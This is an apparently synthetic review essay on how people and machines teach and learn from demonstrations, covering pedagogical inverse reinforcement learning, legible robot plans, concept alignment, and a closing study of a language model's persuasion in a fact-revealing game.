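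The two accounts differ over how much children need abilities specialised for communication. *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* describes the hypothesis that humans evolved a special readiness to recognise certain actions as ostensive, meaning that they openly show an intention to communicate. Ho and colleagues explain pragmatic interpretation using the same planning and inference that people use for ordinary actions. Their model is compatible with an evolved sensitivity to eye contact or to one's own name, but it can also use other evidence that someone is communicating.

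The accounts also seem to differ over what a communicative cue changes. In the blicket simulation, literal and pragmatic observers both consider whether blickets in general are magnetic, and the cue strengthens the conclusion. Natural pedagogy implies that a cue can also broaden the conclusion from this block to the whole kind. Researchers could test this by asking children separately about the block they saw and about new ones.

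### Telling that an action is communicative

The observers in these experiments often had a cue that the action was meant for them, such as a written instruction or an experimenter calling their name. Without a cue, they must judge this from the action itself. Ho and colleagues model this with an uncertain observer, who starts out unsure about both the facts and whether the actor is trying to inform anyone, and updates both beliefs together.

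Suppose this observer watches someone choose between the orange and white tiles, and initially thinks the person is equally likely to be showing or just doing the task. A step on orange raises the probability of showing from 0.50 to 0.66, because a demonstrator almost always steps on orange when it is safe, whereas a doer does so only half the time. A step on white lowers it to 0.40. The observer's belief that orange is safe becomes 0.97 after orange and 0.21 after white. Both values fall between those of the literal and pragmatic observers.

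Ho and colleagues also gave the uncertain observer the paths their participants had taken. The observer assigned a higher probability of communication to the Show group's paths than to the Do group's, by about 0.09 with coloured tiles and 0.17 with jumper tiles. The paths therefore gave some evidence of their purpose, but not much.

Human observers use similar evidence. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed that a movement looks communicative when it quickly becomes clear that no practical goal would produce it. Participants watched a moving point that represented a person walking, and rated how likely the movements were to be meant for someone watching from above. Ratings were higher for paths that departed further from the shortest route (r = 0.80) and for paths with more repetitions. But when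 physical barriers gave the walker a practical reason to take the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

The researchers found a similar effect with videos of hand movements, both in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. When an actor repeated a movement in an unusual position, Tsimane' participants inferred that someone else was in the room in 79 per cent of trials, compared with about 32 per cent for an ordinary movement. Among US participants, the figures were 95 and 25 per cent.

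The loops people made over coloured tiles are repetitive in much the same way. However, a communicative demonstration also achieves something practical, and Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated practical and communicative goals as mutually exclusive. For example, the same swing can drive in a nail and show someone how to use a hammer.

Later work suggests that a recognisable practical goal can make an action look more communicative. Gong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Communicating through Acting*, analysed ratings from 30 students who watched one-second videos of an actress making movements such as drinking from a mug. The movement stayed the same while the researchers varied the position of the object:

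| Where the object was | Average communicativeness rating, out of 7 | Action correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table, within reach but untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| Missing | 3.87 | 42% |

The videos without an object were rated the least communicative, so the lack of a practical purpose is not enough to make an action look communicative. When the object was missing or out of the actress's hand, the actions that viewers recognised more often also tended to receive higher ratings. Gong and colleagues conclude that an action looks most communicative when observers can recognise its goal and also see that the actor is not pursuing it efficiently.

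The actress was miming when she was not holding the object, so the study does not test actions that both teach and complete a task. Still, the result fits Ho and colleagues' idea that demonstrations take their meaning from ordinary tasks. For example, a child who does not know what shoelaces are for cannot tell which of the parent's movements are unusual.

The parent can remove some of the doubt by catching the child's eye or saying "watch this" before starting. Ho and colleagues suggest their framework could explain such cues as early steps in a longer plan, in which a demonstrator first shows that they intend to communicate and then does so.

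## What does the account mean for machines?

A machine that learns from people by inverse reinforcement learning is usually a literal observer, because the standard methods assume that people are only doing the task. In their 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether such a method learns better when people are showing. They gave their participants' paths over the coloured tiles to an existing algorithm, which searches for the reward function that makes the observed moves most probable. The rewards it learned were closer to the true ones when the paths came from the Show group than from the Do group. The same difference appeared with paths generated by the models of showing and doing.

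The model's demonstrator plans for an observer that chooses among eight sets of safe colours, whereas the algorithm adjusts a penalty of any size for each colour. The demonstrations therefore helped a learner that worked differently from the one in the theory. The evidence is limited because Ho and colleagues plotted the difference without reporting a statistical test, and the human paths came from the same 58 people as before.

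### Should a machine assume that people are teaching it?

A machine can evidently benefit from teaching without recognising it. It might learn more by interpreting demonstrations pragmatically, but it could also be wrong about what people are doing. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the possible mistakes. The person may be doing or showing, and the machine may be literal or pragmatic, which gives four pairings. They ranked these by a payoff that the person and the machine share, such as the points the machine later earns:

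pragmatic machine, person showing ≥ literal machine, person showing ≥ literal machine, person doing ≥ pragmatic machine, person doing

The proof has one step for each inequality. The pragmatic machine makes the best possible use of the actions of a person who is showing, so a literal machine cannot do better with that person. A person who is showing chooses actions to suit a literal machine, so they help it at least as much as a person who is only doing the task. The literal machine makes the best possible use of the actions of a person who is only doing the task, so a pragmatic machine cannot do better with that person. The proof holds even if the person is not an ideal teacher, as long as their showing helps a literal machine at least as much as their doing.

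A machine therefore never does better by mistaking a doer for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for a doer. For example, when the orange tile is safe, a person who is only doing the task steps on white half the time. When that happens, a pragmatic machine becomes 97.5 per cent sure that the orange tile is dangerous, while a literal machine becomes only 66 per cent sure. Milli and Dragan illustrate the same problem with a person who may walk on either grass or pavement.

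Whether the overconfidence matters depends on what the machine does next. Suppose it has to cross a new grid, where stepping on orange saves 1.5 points' worth of steps but costs 2 points if orange is dangerous. Crossing is worthwhile unless the machine is more than 75 per cent sure of danger. The literal machine therefore always crosses, and the pragmatic machine crosses only if it saw the person step on orange. If orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the average gains in points are:

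| | Person showing | Person doing |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic machine | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Literal machine | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These numbers fit the ranking, with a tie in the middle. The proof implies that the literal machine has the better worst case. But the pragmatic machine gains more when it is right about the person than it loses when it is wrong, and it does better on average if more than about 37 per cent of people are showing. Which machine is better on average depends on how many people teach and how well their teaching matches the machine's model of it.

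### A test on human teaching

To test the pairings, Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. They built both machines from the 2018 version of the model. Given a path, each machine picked the most probable of the eight sets of safe colours.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic machine was less accurate with the Do group than the literal machine was with the Show group. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the literal machine with the Show group, though this difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic machine did better, so the problem lay in how real teachers differed from the model.

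One difference was that not everyone in the Show group seemed to be teaching. The belief-directed model described only 70 per cent of them better than the instrumental model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30 per cent only did the task, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell by ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed. The pragmatic machine was still more accurate, so this difference explains only part of what happened with real people.

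Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which people switch between doing and showing from one move to the next. It predicted the Show group's moves much better, but a pragmatic machine that used it was no better at inferring the rewards. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring why they do it.

They prove this with a small invented data set, but the example depends on a second error. The machine treats two facts as equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data, and the less accurate model of behaviour happens to compensate. With the right frequencies, the more accurate model would also give the better inferences. That error cannot explain the result with the tiles, where each set of safe colours was equally common. That result more likely arose because people depart from both models in ways nobody has yet identified.

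Human observers of the same paths also gained little from hearing that their partner was trying to teach them. A pragmatic interpretation may not have had much to add. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on machines that are easy to teach, which may be the simpler ones.

### A learner that did gain

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, had more success with a pragmatic learner. Their teacher and learner were simulated robot arms with three blocks to arrange and 35 possible goals. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together and the teacher wants the blue block near the green one. If the teacher moves the blue block over to them, the learner cannot tell whether it is meant to be near the green block or the red one. Moving the green block to the blue one instead makes the goal clear.

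The researchers trained one teacher by rewarding it whenever it could work out its own goal from its movements. When one demonstration could serve two goals, this teacher gave the same demonstration for both goals 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for an ordinary teacher.

The pragmatic learner received the same kind of reward while practising. It interprets a demonstration by asking which goal would have made it move that way itself. Learning to move differently for different goals therefore also helps it to recognise the teacher's goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the results were:

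| Teacher | Learner | Goals correctly inferred | Goals successfully reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% |
| Trained to be clear | Literal | 50% | 63% |
| Trained to be clear | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% |

The pragmatic learner's advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations increased. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal and an ordinary teacher, the pragmatic learner inferred 76 per cent of goals correctly and the literal learner 75 per cent.

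The pragmatic learner improved most with the ordinary teacher, the pairing that came last in Milli and Dragan's ranking. The two results are compatible because this learner does not assume that the teacher is trying to inform it. It is pragmatic in a looser sense than the observer in Ho's account, so it does not risk mistaking someone who is just doing a task for someone who is teaching. Human teachers would also provide a harder test than this experiment, in which teacher and learner had identical bodies and the teacher confirmed or rejected every guess.

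### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration can teach only what actions can convey. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared demonstration with language in a two-player game. The learner collected objects that differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Some kinds earned a point and others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. After each turn, the teacher either sent written messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

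Language and demonstration worked about equally well when a single feature decided the value, such as blue being good and pink bad, but language worked much better for complicated rules. Based on the study's regression coefficients, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one.

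In a second experiment, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours, shapes or fill. Their written teaching was much less effective, because they could not write "filled pink shapes", for example, and had to point out individual objects. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. This could matter for a machine that does not divide up the world as its teacher does, because a demonstration can still be useful without the shared categories that make words efficient.

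Three-quarters of the demonstrations in this experiment earned the highest possible score on the level, so most teachers taught by doing the task as well as they could. Teachers who could see the features did this about as often as those who could not. The demonstrations were more like ordinary attempts at the task than like the deliberate detours over coloured tiles, perhaps because collecting many good objects was already a reasonable way to show which ones were good.

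Interpreting a demonstration requires some idea of how the demonstrator sees the task, even though it does not require shared words. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which Ho co-authored, gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers fast food.

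The proposed remedy is to infer the person's rewards and their view of the task together:

P(reward function, view of the task | path) ∝ P(path | reward function, view of the task) × P(reward function, view of the task)

Rane and colleagues tested this on grids in which blocks had passable gaps that were easy to overlook. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred a pink goal but had not noticed the gaps, so they reached it in only one of three grids and went to a yellow goal in the others. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred with confidence that the person preferred yellow. The joint method and 70 per cent of the 100 human participants correctly inferred that the person preferred pink. In each of the three easier cases, at least 98 per cent of participants were right.

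The participants had a lot of help. The instructions warned them that people might miss the gaps, and the researchers asked them directly whether each person had noticed them. The joint method also had only a few hand-written views of the task to consider. A machine in a real kitchen or hospital would first have to identify the ways a person might misunderstand the situation.

A pragmatic machine could be especially prone to this kind of error, since it learns so much from what a demonstrator doesn't do. If someone never steps on the orange tile because they didn't notice it, the machine will take this as a warning.

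### Machines that show

Machines can also choose actions that make their own goals clear to people. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map that lacks the obstacles the robot has detected. The robot therefore evaluates each route as it would look on the commander's map, and may cross rough ground to avoid seeming to head for the wrong room.

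The method uses existing planning software to generate up to 200 plans that reach the goal. After every step of a plan, a simulated observer estimates how likely each possible goal is. The more wasteful the steps so far would be for someone pursuing a goal, the less likely the observer rates that goal. The program picks the plan with the highest average clarity after subtracting a penalty for length. Like Ho's later model, it balances being understood against doing the task efficiently, but it compares complete plans, as the 2016 rule did.

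Across nine kinds of planning problem, plans chosen with no penalty for length scored 54 per cent higher for clarity than the most efficient plans but were about twice as long. With a small penalty, the chosen plans were 16 per cent clearer and 36 per cent longer, and a larger penalty removed almost all of both differences. In block-stacking, plans chosen without a penalty were about six times as long as the most efficient ones. Persiani and Hellström found that in some problems a robot could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions, much as the 2016 model predicts for human demonstrators.

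Only simulated observers judged these plans, and a robot that goes round in circles might confuse a person. Persiani and Hellström do cite earlier experiments by Anca Dragan and her colleagues in which people worked with a robot arm. Movements designed to reveal the arm's goal made it easier to interpret and the collaboration smoother.

In this method, programmers supply the model of the observer. A more general machine would have to work out for itself what people believe and how to change those beliefs. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that psychologists have mostly treated theory of mind as a way to predict people, although people also use it to plan how to influence one another. Teaching by demonstration is one of their examples.

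Predicting what someone will do takes different knowledge from planning how to change it. Suppose Harold wants lunch from a food truck that has moved to the south car park, but he thinks it is still in the north one. His friend Grace may have noticed that he uses the south door only when the truck is on that side. She can use this to predict where he is going, but sending him out of the south door would not help, because he would walk round to the north. She has to change his false belief, for example by getting him to look out of a south window. Ho and colleagues think people often manage with habits and learned associations, and need this kind of causal reasoning mainly when a situation is new.

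Their article is about people and does not discuss language models. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used its ideas to test OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025. Ho was not an author of that paper. In its game, a persuader uses chat to try to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects. To win against a target who weighs the facts strictly, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold certain others. Which facts these are depends on what the target knows and wants.

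Some persuaders could see this information, while others had to ask for it. The target was either a program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to relevant facts, or a human. The persuaders' success rates were:

| Target | Persuader | Could see what the target knew and wanted | Had to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Program | Human | 22% | 29% |
| Human with assigned preferences | o3 | 66% | 51% |
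| Human with assigned preferences | Human | 35% | 34% |
| Human with their own preferences | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| Human with their own preferences | Human | 54% | 37% |

Revealing facts at random would persuade the program at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning over other minds and persuaded people by other means. When it had to find out what the program knew and wanted, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

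The conclusion seems too broad. When o3 could see what the program knew and wanted, it was far better than people at working out which facts would change the program's choice, but it failed when it had to collect that information first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, or a partner who never volunteered anything, could also explain the failure. In Ho's model, the demonstrator knows the observer's beliefs from the start, so the closest comparison is the condition in which o3 did well. The test also covers only one model, and developers have since released much more capable ones.
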